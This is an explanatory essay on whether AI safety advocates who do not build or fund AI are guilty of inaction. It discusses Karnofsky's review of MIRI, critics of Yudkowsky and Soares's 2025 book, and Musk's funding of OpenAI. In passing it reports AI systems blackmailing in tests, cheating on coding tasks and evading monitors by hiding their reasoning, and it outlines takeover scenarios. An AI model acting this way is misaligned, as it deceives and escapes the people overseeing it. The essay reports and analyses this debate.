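# Why AI safety advocates who have not built or funded AI projects are sometimes criticised for inaction

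## What the charge of inaction says and the reply from comparative advantage

An AI safety advocate is someone who publicly argues that advanced artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm and that this should change what people do. The harms they warn of include AI systems escaping human control and taking over, AI strengthening authoritarian governments, and people using AI to engineer deadly pandemics. Some advocates meet with lawmakers or with staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others organise protests and boycotts or write for the public. *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, credits advocates with a crucial part in passing SB-53, a California law of September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, protect whistleblowers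 and report catastrophic incidents.

Advocacy is one of several kinds of work on AI safety. Technical safety researchers study how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test whether they do. Policy researchers work out what governments or companies should do about AI. Other people build AI systems or safety techniques, or fund those who do. Many advocates do none of this, and critics sometimes ask why, if the danger is so great, they have not built, funded or given up anything. The charge of inaction is that these advocates' actions do not match their warnings.

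Critics usually make the charge in a sentence or two, without separating three different arguments: that the advocate does not understand AI, does not believe the warning, or is failing in a duty. These arguments are easy to confuse, but they rest on different premises, and different facts would refute them.

### Competence, sincerity and duty

The competence argument concerns what the advocate knows:

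1. Only people who have built AI systems understand them well enough to judge how dangerous they are.
2. The advocate has never built one.
3. Therefore the advocate cannot judge how dangerous AI is.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise. That premise would be false if people who had never built AI forecast its course about as well as people who had, which a record of dated forecasts could show. The relevance of building experience also depends on what the advocate is claiming. People who have trained models are best placed to judge whether a training method makes a model deceptive, but their experience gives little help in judging whether a government would misuse a surveillance tool. And when experienced builders issue the same warning as the advocate, a listener can rely on them and disregard the advocate's background. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is a leading AI scientist who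 also campaigns.

The sincerity argument infers belief from behaviour:

1. Anyone who truly believed that AI could cause a catastrophe would build, fund or give up something to prevent it.
2. The advocate has done none of these things.
3. Therefore the advocate does not truly believe it.

This argument fails if there is another good explanation for the same behaviour. The advocate may think building AI increases the danger, have no useful way to build it, or be weak-willed. The second premise can also be false if the advocate gave up something the critic did not count, such as a better-paid career.

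The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *You Don't Believe You!* that when people act against their own moral views, the most likely explanation is a flawed character, but when they act against their own factual claims, it is that they do not believe them. For example, someone who says that vegan food is always tastier, cheaper and healthier, but eats meat anyway, probably does not think so. Caplan was not writing about AI, but a warning of catastrophe is a factual claim, so his distinction suggests that advocates who do not act on their warnings may not believe them.

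The parallel is weaker than it looks, because tasty, cheap food benefits the person who eats it, while a year spent on safety tools barely changes the builder's own chance of surviving, and most of any good it does goes to other people. A selfish but sincere believer might therefore do nothing. Inaction conflicts with the belief only if we add a moral premise about what people owe each other, and that puts the case in Caplan's less revealing category.

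In *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, the philosopher Scott Aikin (2008) adds that a charge of hypocrisy counts against a speaker's sincerity only if the speaker regularly breaks their own advice, in similar circumstances and at about the same time as giving it. A vegetarian who once ate ribs is still a sincere vegetarian. A father who smokes while telling his son not to is more open to the charge. For AI, the condition about similar circumstances matters most. An advocate who asks lawmakers to pass laws and companies to test their models, but is neither a lawmaker nor a company, does not break their own advice by not building AI projects, whereas an advocate who urges listeners to donate and gives nothing does break it.

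The duty argument is about blame:

1. People who can reduce a grave danger at reasonable cost to themselves ought to do so.
2. The advocate could reduce the danger from AI at reasonable cost by building or funding.
3. The advocate does neither, and does nothing else that helps as much.
4. Therefore the advocate is at fault.

The second premise is false if the advocate would be bad at building and has no money to give, or if the available projects would add to the danger. The third is false if the advocacy does as much good as building or funding would. Critics tend to omit the second half of the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

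These arguments are hard to combine. A critic who uses the duty argument has to accept that the danger is real, which is the advocate's main point. The duty argument also applies to sincere advocates, who are, if anything, more at fault for doing nothing. The competence argument weakens any duty to build, because people too ignorant to judge AI should not be building it, but it leaves a duty to pay somebody competent.

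### When listeners must take the speaker's word

None of this shows that the warning is false, just as a father's smoking doesn't make him wrong that smoking is harmful. An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, whoever makes it.

A speaker's conduct starts to matter when they ask for trust. Jason (2011), in *Does Virtue Epistemology Provide a Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?*, limits this to testimony, where "the person is the evidence". A jury that cannot check what a witness saw has good reason to ask whether the witness is biased or was drunk, but no reason to ask about traits that do not bear on the testimony.

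Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, put a similar point in terms of probability in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). Suppose that a garden sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and that the pavement is slippery for 90% of the time it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky argued that truth affects expert opinion in the same indirect way, through the arguments that experts see. For a listener who has the whole argument and can follow it,

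$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument, expert}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument})$$

He conceded that the equation never holds exactly in practice, because a good authority is more likely to know of counter-evidence and some steps in an argument rest on judgment that takes decades to acquire. A reader commented on the essay that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

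Warnings about AI fit the equation poorly, because they concern systems that do not exist yet and few listeners can check the technical parts. Most listeners rely to some degree on the speaker, which makes the arguments about competence and sincerity relevant. Experimenters have measured how far audiences discount a speaker who does not act. But a speaker's record of judgment seems a better guide to competence than a list of things built. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for ways to do the most good, examines Yudkowsky's record. It argues that in the early and mid-2000s nobody had grounds for great confidence in a very fast leap in AI's abilities, because the case for one had large gaps.

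Jason imagines a US senator with no scientific training who must vote on a climate bill after hearing two climatologists. He advises the senator not to weigh the scientists' personalities and to call more experts, since even six opinions are much better than two. A lawmaker who hears an alarming claim from an advocate with no technical background can likewise avoid the question by asking several people who have built AI whether they agree, which would settle more than an inquiry into the advocate's career.

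### The reply from comparative advantage

The main reply to the duty argument is that different people do the most good in different work. The precise version of this reply uses comparative advantage, an idea from economics that David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even if it is worse than its partner at making everything. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than someone else would.

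Suppose Ana and Ben both work on AI safety. In a year, each can produce either the research results or the policy briefings shown here, or a mix of the two in proportion to the time spent on each.

| | Research results | Policy briefings | Briefings forgone per research result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Ana is better at both. She is six times as productive as Ben in research, however, and only twice as productive in briefing. If $b$ is the number of briefings a person can write in a year and $r$ the number of research results, Ben has the comparative advantage in briefing because

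$$\frac{b_{\text{Ben}}}{r_{\text{Ben}}} = \frac{6}{1} > \frac{12}{6} = \frac{b_{\text{Ana}}}{r_{\text{Ana}}}$$

If Ana and Ben each split the year equally between research and briefings, Ana produces 3 results and 6 briefings, and Ben produces half a result and 3 briefings. If Ben only writes briefings, he produces 6. Ana can then write another 3 in a quarter of her year and spend the rest on research. Together they still produce 9 briefings, but 4.5 research results instead of 3.5.

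| How they divide the year | Research results | Policy briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Each splits the year equally | 3.5 | 9 |
| Ben only briefs, Ana briefs for a quarter of the year | 4.5 | 9 |
| Ben only does research, Ana briefs for three quarters of the year | 2.5 | 9 |

The last row shows what happens if a critic shames Ben into working in the laboratory. He produces his one result and looks more serious, but Ana has to cover the briefings, so the pair produce 2 fewer results than they could have and AI safety is worse off.

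The reply from comparative advantage is a good answer to the claim that every advocate has a duty to build. It also helps against the sincerity argument, because it gives a reason for not building that a sincere advocate could have. It does not answer the competence argument, since Ben may well be writing briefings because he is poor at research, as the critic said.

### Where the reply stops working

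The calculation holds only if the nine briefings are worth having. If lawmakers ignore them, Ana and Ben should both do research full time and produce 7 results, because Ben's single result is worth more than six unread briefings. Comparative advantage determines who should do a task once people want it done, but whether the task is worth doing needs a separate argument. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at*, a 2022 post by someone who hires for an effective altruism organisation, describes applicants who mistakenly reason that they should stay in their jobs because they are the best in the world at tuning their employer's obscure database, without asking how useful that work is to the world.

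The evidence that AI safety needs more advocacy is mixed. An 80,000 Hours guide cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance, but people disagree about the right balance of staff between research and advocacy. The guide also warns that a campaign's effects are highly uncertain and that bad advocacy can harm its own cause, because after one poor meeting a lawmaker's staff may stop meeting with other groups.

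The reply also depends on how people respond to each other. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example in which Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave 1 or 4. If outreach has room for both, they should both do it, for a total of 11, and comparative advantage is irrelevant. If each field has room for only one person, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, because 7 + 1 is more than 2 + 4. But if Dave will do outreach regardless, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and should do research. An advocate who says that others will do the technical work is making a factual claim that may be wrong.

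The example of Carlie and Dave also shows that the ratio rule does not always work. Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4, so the rule that worked for Ana and Ben would wrongly put Carlie in research. Ana and Ben could divide their time between two products, whereas Carlie and Dave each have to fill one whole post, and their output in both fields is measured in the same units of impact. The choice therefore depends on the difference between each person's output in the two fields. Carlie would lose 5 units by moving from outreach to research and Dave would lose 3, so Dave should take the research post.

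The reply from comparative advantage is weakest as a defence for not giving money. In *Money: The Unit of Caring* (2009), Yudkowsky used comparative advantage to argue for giving. A lawyer who wants to help a soup kitchen can volunteer there for an hour, or work an extra hour at the office and pay someone to serve soup for five hours. Specialising helps the kitchen only if the lawyer then hands over the money. An advocate who cannot write code can fairly leave coding to others, but a wealthy advocate cannot leave giving to others on the same grounds, because a donation takes almost no time away from advocacy and might pay for another Ana. Such an advocate needs another defence, such as that no available project is any good, which a critic can check project by project.

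The people who should donate are sometimes those with less to give. In another of 80,000 Hours' examples, a community has 30 people like Carlie, who can each produce 3 units of value or donate $4, and 30 like Dave, who can each produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each person who does the work costs $2. If all the Daves donate, their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies donate instead, their $80 pays for everyone else, but the total is only 60 units. The Daves should donate because they can give half as much as the Carlies but produce only a third as much.

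### Personal fit

To find their comparative advantage, people would need to know how good everyone else is at each job, and nobody has a table like Ana and Ben's for the real field. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to start with the job in which they would have the most impact if they ignored coordination, and to adjust if they learn something about other people in the field. That starting point depends on how much good the role does and on personal fit, meaning how productive someone would be in the job over the long term compared with the other people likely to take it.

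Holden Karnofsky, who helped build the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, centres his career advice on fit. In *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, Karnofsky (2021) advised people who give great weight to the long-run future to think about aptitudes, which are skills that a person can build in one job and carry to another. His list includes software engineering and several kinds of research, as well as communicating ideas to big audiences and rising through a government. On this view, advocacy is as much an aptitude as engineering is.

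In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky explained why he puts building aptitudes ahead of choosing the best cause or career path. He argued that employers want incredible people far more than great ones, and great ones far more than good ones, and that few people can predict which path will matter most with enough confidence to outweigh that. He expects more from someone who excels in an unfashionable job and is ready to switch than from someone barely hanging on to a coveted one. By this reasoning, a gifted speaker would be making a mistake by becoming a mediocre engineer to satisfy a critic.

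An advocate's claim of fit can be wrong, however. Karnofsky recommends focusing on aptitudes partly because people can find out whether they have them. After a year in government, for example, colleagues can say whether a newcomer is doing well or stalling. An advocate who cites fit should be able to point to similar evidence, but it is harder to get in advocacy than in engineering, where a program runs or fails. As 80,000 Hours notes, several groups may claim partial credit for the same law. Bad timing or industry opposition can also defeat a bill however good its supporters were, so an advocate with poor fit could take years to find out.

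## Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute and Holden Karnofsky's 2012 review

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld, explained at length why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute to donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped found this nonprofit, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 and worked there on the dangers of AI. People kept asking Karnofsky and Hassenfeld to evaluate it. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky had already written that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

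The institute wanted to build "Friendly" AI, a machine far more intelligent than people and with goals that fit what people want, or else to develop a theory that would help others build one. But its staff spent much of their time writing essays for LessWrong, a website about how to reason well, running a conference called the Singularity Summit, and teaching rationality in a programme that was about to become a separate organisation. Yudkowsky was planning books for general readers.

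### Karnofsky's objections

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky criticised both the institute and its plan. He imagined that the institute had finished a Friendly AI, believed its proof of safety was airtight, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

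Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best action and leaves the user to decide whether to take it, as Google Maps does with routes, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. He expected that advanced AI could run as a tool, so he argued that the institute's theory of Friendly agents would probably have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make extinction more likely.

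Karnofsky wanted evidence that the institute's staff could do difficult things well, and he did not find it in their record. He was not asking them to build AI and, if anything, was afraid that they would. He thought they had passed up chances to pursue achievements that outsiders would recognise, which would have tested their ability. He suggested endorsements from impressive people and harmless innovations, preferably ones that would sell. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. Their talks gave him the impression that they disagreed.

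He also saw a gap between the institute's goals and its activities. It published little for the size of its staff, and its essays and rationality training neither advanced the theory of Friendly AI nor reached the people most likely to build advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and one of the institute's main donors, had also wanted more research. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), he told Karnofsky that he would like to see more tools for making AI development safer, such as hidden tripwires that shut down an AI when it behaves unexpectedly.

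In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky thought a loss of this size in so small an organisation showed a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

These complaints are all about competence, in a broader sense than whether an advocate understands AI. Karnofsky praised the staff's sincere wish to help the world as much as they could. He gave competence so much weight because the institute, unlike a charity that hands out bed nets, was not repeating something that had worked before, so a donor had little to judge except the people.

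Some supporters answered that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument and pointed out that the institute's own leading figures did too. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

### Whether success is evidence of rationality

The institute's supporters often credited its staff with unusual insight into rationality. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on the subject, and enjoyed them. He compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which may be accurate without showing that the writer can play. He argued that the best evidence of superior rationality would be commercial success, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power. He quoted Yudkowsky's own warning against calling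 anyone a rationalist except the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood the word "rationality". Psychologists who study rationality measure how well people avoid errors of reasoning, and in their studies this ability predicts success only weakly. Karnofsky answered that among people as privileged as the institute's staff, that ability predicts success strongly.

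It matters a good deal who was right. If $R$ means that someone is unusually rational and $S$ that they have an impressive success, then learning that they have no such success multiplies the odds of $R$ by

$$\frac{1-P(S\mid R)}{1-P(S\mid \text{not } R)}$$

Suppose 30% of unusually rational people succeed, compared with 20% of other people. The factor is then 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, and a listener who started with an estimate of 50% should lower it only to 47%. If 60% of the unusually rational succeed, the factor is 0.5 and the estimate should fall to 33%. These percentages are invented. Neither man had figures for people like the institute's staff, and the tests Muehlhauser relied on cover a narrower skill than the one Karnofsky had in mind.

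A lack of success is also weaker evidence about people who have not pursued it. Muehlhauser said that the institute had often considered commercial products but that most would have distracted it from its mission. This is a fair reason for having no products, but it does little to support the claim to special insight, which needed some separate evidence, particularly if the institute was going to train other people.

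### What the institute conceded

Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's review and replied that some of its complaints were correct, especially those about the institute's past organisational competence, and that the institute had never clearly answered the incorrect ones in writing. Karnofsky counted this reply strongly in the institute's favour.

Muehlhauser later also conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and, as far as he knew, had not tried very hard to get them. He wrote that its leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation. He had no management experience when he took over, but found that he could solve almost every problem by reading what experts said, asking people who had solved it before, and doing what they told him. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

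Yudkowsky added that he had lacked the ability to run the institute and had known it. He had hoped that others would run it while he did research and wrote the Sequences, but they had not succeeded. His case shows how the reply from comparative advantage can fail in practice. He may well have been right to write instead of manage, but he was relying on somebody else to run the institute.

On the gap between goals and activities, Muehlhauser gave a real defence. A research team for Friendly AI would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had neither, so it had spent its time building a movement that could supply both. He listed three achievements:

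- the Sequences
- *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky that had caught the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists
- the Singularity Summit, which had drawn in people such as the philosopher David Chalmers

Karnofsky had read or attended all three. He had enjoyed them, he said, but they were not enough.

### Why a broad mission needs a better organisation

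Karnofsky explained why with three possible readings of the institute's mission: assembling a team to build a Friendly AI, developing a theory of Friendliness for another team to use, or trying to reduce the risks from AI in whatever way worked.

The replies had relied mostly on the third reading, and Karnofsky agreed that it weakened several of his criticisms, since a novel or a conference can count as part of a mission to do whatever helps. But he argued that the broader the mission, the more impressive the organisation must be. When an organisation promises one specific theory, a donor can find out who else is working on it, agree on what the organisation should deliver, and complain if nothing arrives. A promise to reduce risk in general gives the donor much less to check, so the donor has to be very confident in the organisation's people.

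This seems like good advice for donors, and it applies to individual advocates too. Someone whose stated aim is to "help with AI safety" can count almost anything as action, so a charge of inaction is equally hard to prove or rebut.

However, the rule could leave donors waiting for an organisation that might never appear. Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard for the third mission, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors saved their money instead. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky seemed to think it was enough that the risk was overwhelmingly important and that the institute compared well with others working on it, whereas Karnofsky wanted to compare the institute with every charity that asks for donations.

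Yudkowsky answered only the objection about tools, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that advice can be as dangerous as action. In his example, a patient asks a system that only gives advice for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It reports that death is unavoidable, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that preventing such failures takes much the same skills whether the system acts or only advises, so the world needs people who specialise in them, just as it needs specialists in philanthropy like Karnofsky. This is a good argument for having such specialists, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky's other question, whether the institute's staff were the right ones.

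### Karnofsky changes his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had gone from sceptic to advocate, as he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, shows which parts of the review he gave up.

Karnofsky mainly changed his mind about why experts had ignored the institute. In 2012 he had assumed that an important topic must have qualified experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had strong arguments against it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss it. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message seemed to Karnofsky very similar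 to the institute's. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, the prominent researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher reply with the argument about tools that Karnofsky himself had made. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise.

He also became less confident in the tool argument itself. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, was attracting a lot of excitement, and it seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

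Karnofsky had also once tried to think more like people with strong objective accomplishments, but he came to believe that they were often too busy to think carefully about unusual questions, or had developed habits of thought suited to their own work. Successful machine learning researchers, for example, had not necessarily reflected on the long-term risks of AI. This counts against the first premise of the competence argument, that only people who have built AI can judge how dangerous it is. However, it is only his impression of the people he met, and he said that a changing social circle had played a minor part in his change of view.

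Karnofsky stood by some of his earlier criticism. He wrote that MIRI had become more focused and better run since 2012, but this hardly withdrew his original complaint. He still thought that many effective altruists paid too little attention to feedback. He now credited their community with drawing attention to AI risk, but called his change of mind about its accomplishments moderate.

After the review, Open Philanthropy funded the institute. In an October 2016 email, Yudkowsky mentioned a grant of $500,000, nearly as much as the institute's entire 2009 budget. Larger grants came later.

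### From research to campaigning

MIRI did more technical work after the review. In October 2013 Karnofsky discussed MIRI's strategy with its leaders. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky planned to write up open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, and the researcher Paul Christiano was developing mathematics that had come out of a MIRI workshop the year before. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the advisers who came with Karnofsky, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

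In 2017 MIRI started a new research programme and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed, and that neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, had enough hope in the programme to keep it as their main effort. In early 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research.

Karnofsky predicted in 2012 that the institute's theory would most likely prove irrelevant, and by MIRI's own account a large part of its later research failed. He also complained about its writing and community-building, but these seem to have done more good than the research by his later standards, since he went on to praise drawing attention to AI risk. Bostrom also deserves much of the credit for drawing that attention.

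MIRI's change of strategy also affects what critics can fairly ask of it. It now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, and Yudkowsky has condemned the founding of OpenAI. If MIRI built superintelligent AI itself, it would be breaking its own advice, and Aikin says that kind of inconsistency can count against a speaker's sincerity. Critics can still fairly ask whether MIRI's campaign is based on good evidence.

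### The 2025 book and its critics

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked the book for lacking evidence. They founded Mechanize, a company that sells environments for training AI systems and wants to automate work, so they would lose a lot if governments adopted the book's proposals. They open by saying that critics accuse them of destroying the world with their work. Their stake is a reason not to take their word, but readers can judge most of their arguments without relying on it.

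Their central complaint is that the theory makes predictions about future superintelligent AI but none that anyone could test on earlier systems. Yudkowsky has bet Bryan Caplan that AI will end the world before 2030, but that bet concerns the final catastrophe, so it does not answer the objection. In an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares do list bad behaviour by existing AI systems, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human vices, so they are poor evidence that AI has alien drives. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

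A LessWrong user, S.K., answered the essay point by point. S.K. argued that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. If this is right, we should expect good behaviour today whether or not the book is correct, so that behaviour tells us little. But this also makes the theory harder to test, which was the original complaint. S.K. also pointed out that Grok's alleged instructions were only not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to them by playing Hitler. I doubt either side can win this exchange until someone says in advance which behaviour would count as alien and which as human.

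The two sides also disagree about trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that most technologies improve gradually, and that developers made chatbots much easier to control by releasing them and fixing the problems that appeared. S.K. cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a fictional company improves its models step by step and misses the dangerous change because its researchers can no longer read the models' reasoning. The scenario illustrates how gradual improvement could fail, but it is fiction and so isn't evidence of how likely that is.

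A reviewer on the effective altruism forum called the book empty, complaining that Yudkowsky and Soares insist that machines will become intelligent but don't examine how computers work or whether finding correlations in data could ever lead to original thought. One reader answered that the book is about what happens *if* anyone builds such a machine, and that it would be ironic for Yudkowsky and Soares to explain how. Another defended the reviewer, arguing that a worldwide halt to research only makes sense if the machine is likely to arrive fairly soon.

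The criticism from Mechanize's founders and this reviewer would be just as strong or weak if Yudkowsky had built AI himself. A commenter elsewhere on the same forum did object to his lack of experience, writing that he has no education, training or engineering experience in deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* mentions that he never attended college. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's technical knowledge deserved close scrutiny because MIRI was asking for millions of dollars in donations and trying to influence governments.

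A MIRI employee answered that Yudkowsky's argument had never depended on any one kind of AI. A spectator can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. The employee added that experts are divided, and that some of the most respected, including Geoffrey Hinton, think Yudkowsky is worth listening to. The commenter replied that Hinton shares the general worry but has not vouched for Yudkowsky's grasp of deep learning.

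I think the commenter has a point, because the book goes beyond the general worry to make a claim about what current training methods do to a model's preferences, and experience of training models is relevant to that claim. The chess comparison doesn't settle the question either, because we know that a chess program is trying to win, while what a trained AI would try to do is in dispute.

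## Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and other advocates who did build or fund AI

Some AI safety advocates have built or funded AI projects. The best documented case is Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who helped to start OpenAI, fell out with its other founders and later sued them. The lawsuit made years of private emails public, so anyone can compare what he said he believed with what he promised and paid.

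### What Musk promised and what he gave

In November 2015 Musk was planning an AI laboratory with Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. In an email, he offered it as much of his time as would be useful, even if that left less for Tesla and SpaceX. He applied the first premise of the sincerity argument to himself, writing that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, then "action should follow belief". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the email among the trial exhibits.

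Musk was also worried about Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and, as Fortune (2026) reported, traced OpenAI to a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist". According to the undisputed facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 court ruling, the founders agreed that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015.

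Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, which Musk thought sounded hopeless next to what Google could spend. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, he proposed announcing $1 billion, as OpenAI then did, and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent up to September 2020. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put its total donations between 2016 and 2020 at about $133.2 million, which makes Musk's share 29%. On a literal reading of his offer, he would have owed about $867 million more. However, the offer had no deadline, and he fell out with the other founders within two years.

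Musk's accounts of how much he gave OpenAI have varied. In 2023 he posted that he had donated $100 million. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes a 2022 text to Altman in which Musk claimed to have provided almost all the earliest funding. That claim may be more accurate for OpenAI's first year than for the whole period.

Even Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, faced a complaint about not giving enough. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him to admit that he had not contributed anywhere near $1 billion. Musk said he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms" but had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. Savitt was asking about a promise, a narrower question than whether Musk had done enough about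 a danger he believed in. Altman made a broader complaint in court, testifying that Musk had "abandoned us" and put the mission in jeopardy.

### Why Musk stopped paying

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would cost far more than donors would give, and began negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI says Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. One proposal from that September would have given him 51.2% and the other three founders 11% each. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the structure would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined.

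Musk had let his quarterly payment lapse in August. On 20 September he told the others to leave or to carry on as a nonprofit, and said he would pay nothing more until they committed to stay. Altman and Brockman assured him they wanted to keep the nonprofit. But in November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he could not say they were committed to it, because if they became a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie".

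Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying the organisation's rent. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 and transferred all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

In 2024 Musk sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had paid for. The jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had deceived him. Musk said he would appeal.

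### From the pause letter to xAI

In early 2023 Musk signed an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. This looks hypocritical by Aikin's test, because the advice and the conduct concerned the same activity and came close together. Musk's best defence is that the signatories wanted everyone to pause at once. Nobody did, and a person can favour a joint pause without wanting to pause alone. At the trial he accepted that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk", including at xAI.

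Musk's gifts to OpenAI are fairly good evidence that his fear of AI was sincere, because they earned him nothing. In 2019 he asked Altman to state publicly that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Founding xAI is much weaker evidence. Someone who was terrified of AI and wanted it in safe hands might start an AI company, but so might someone who wanted wealth or control. A critic who treats building AI as proof of sincere concern would have to conclude that every AI entrepreneur is sincerely concerned.

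### Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Moskovitz

Holden Karnofsky, who had once refused to recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors, joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money itself, mainly by giving it a say in OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

According to Landau-Taylor (2025) in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Dario Amodei, Karnofsky's former roommate, and Daniela Amodei, Karnofsky's wife, left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took his place and later joined the attempt to remove Altman.

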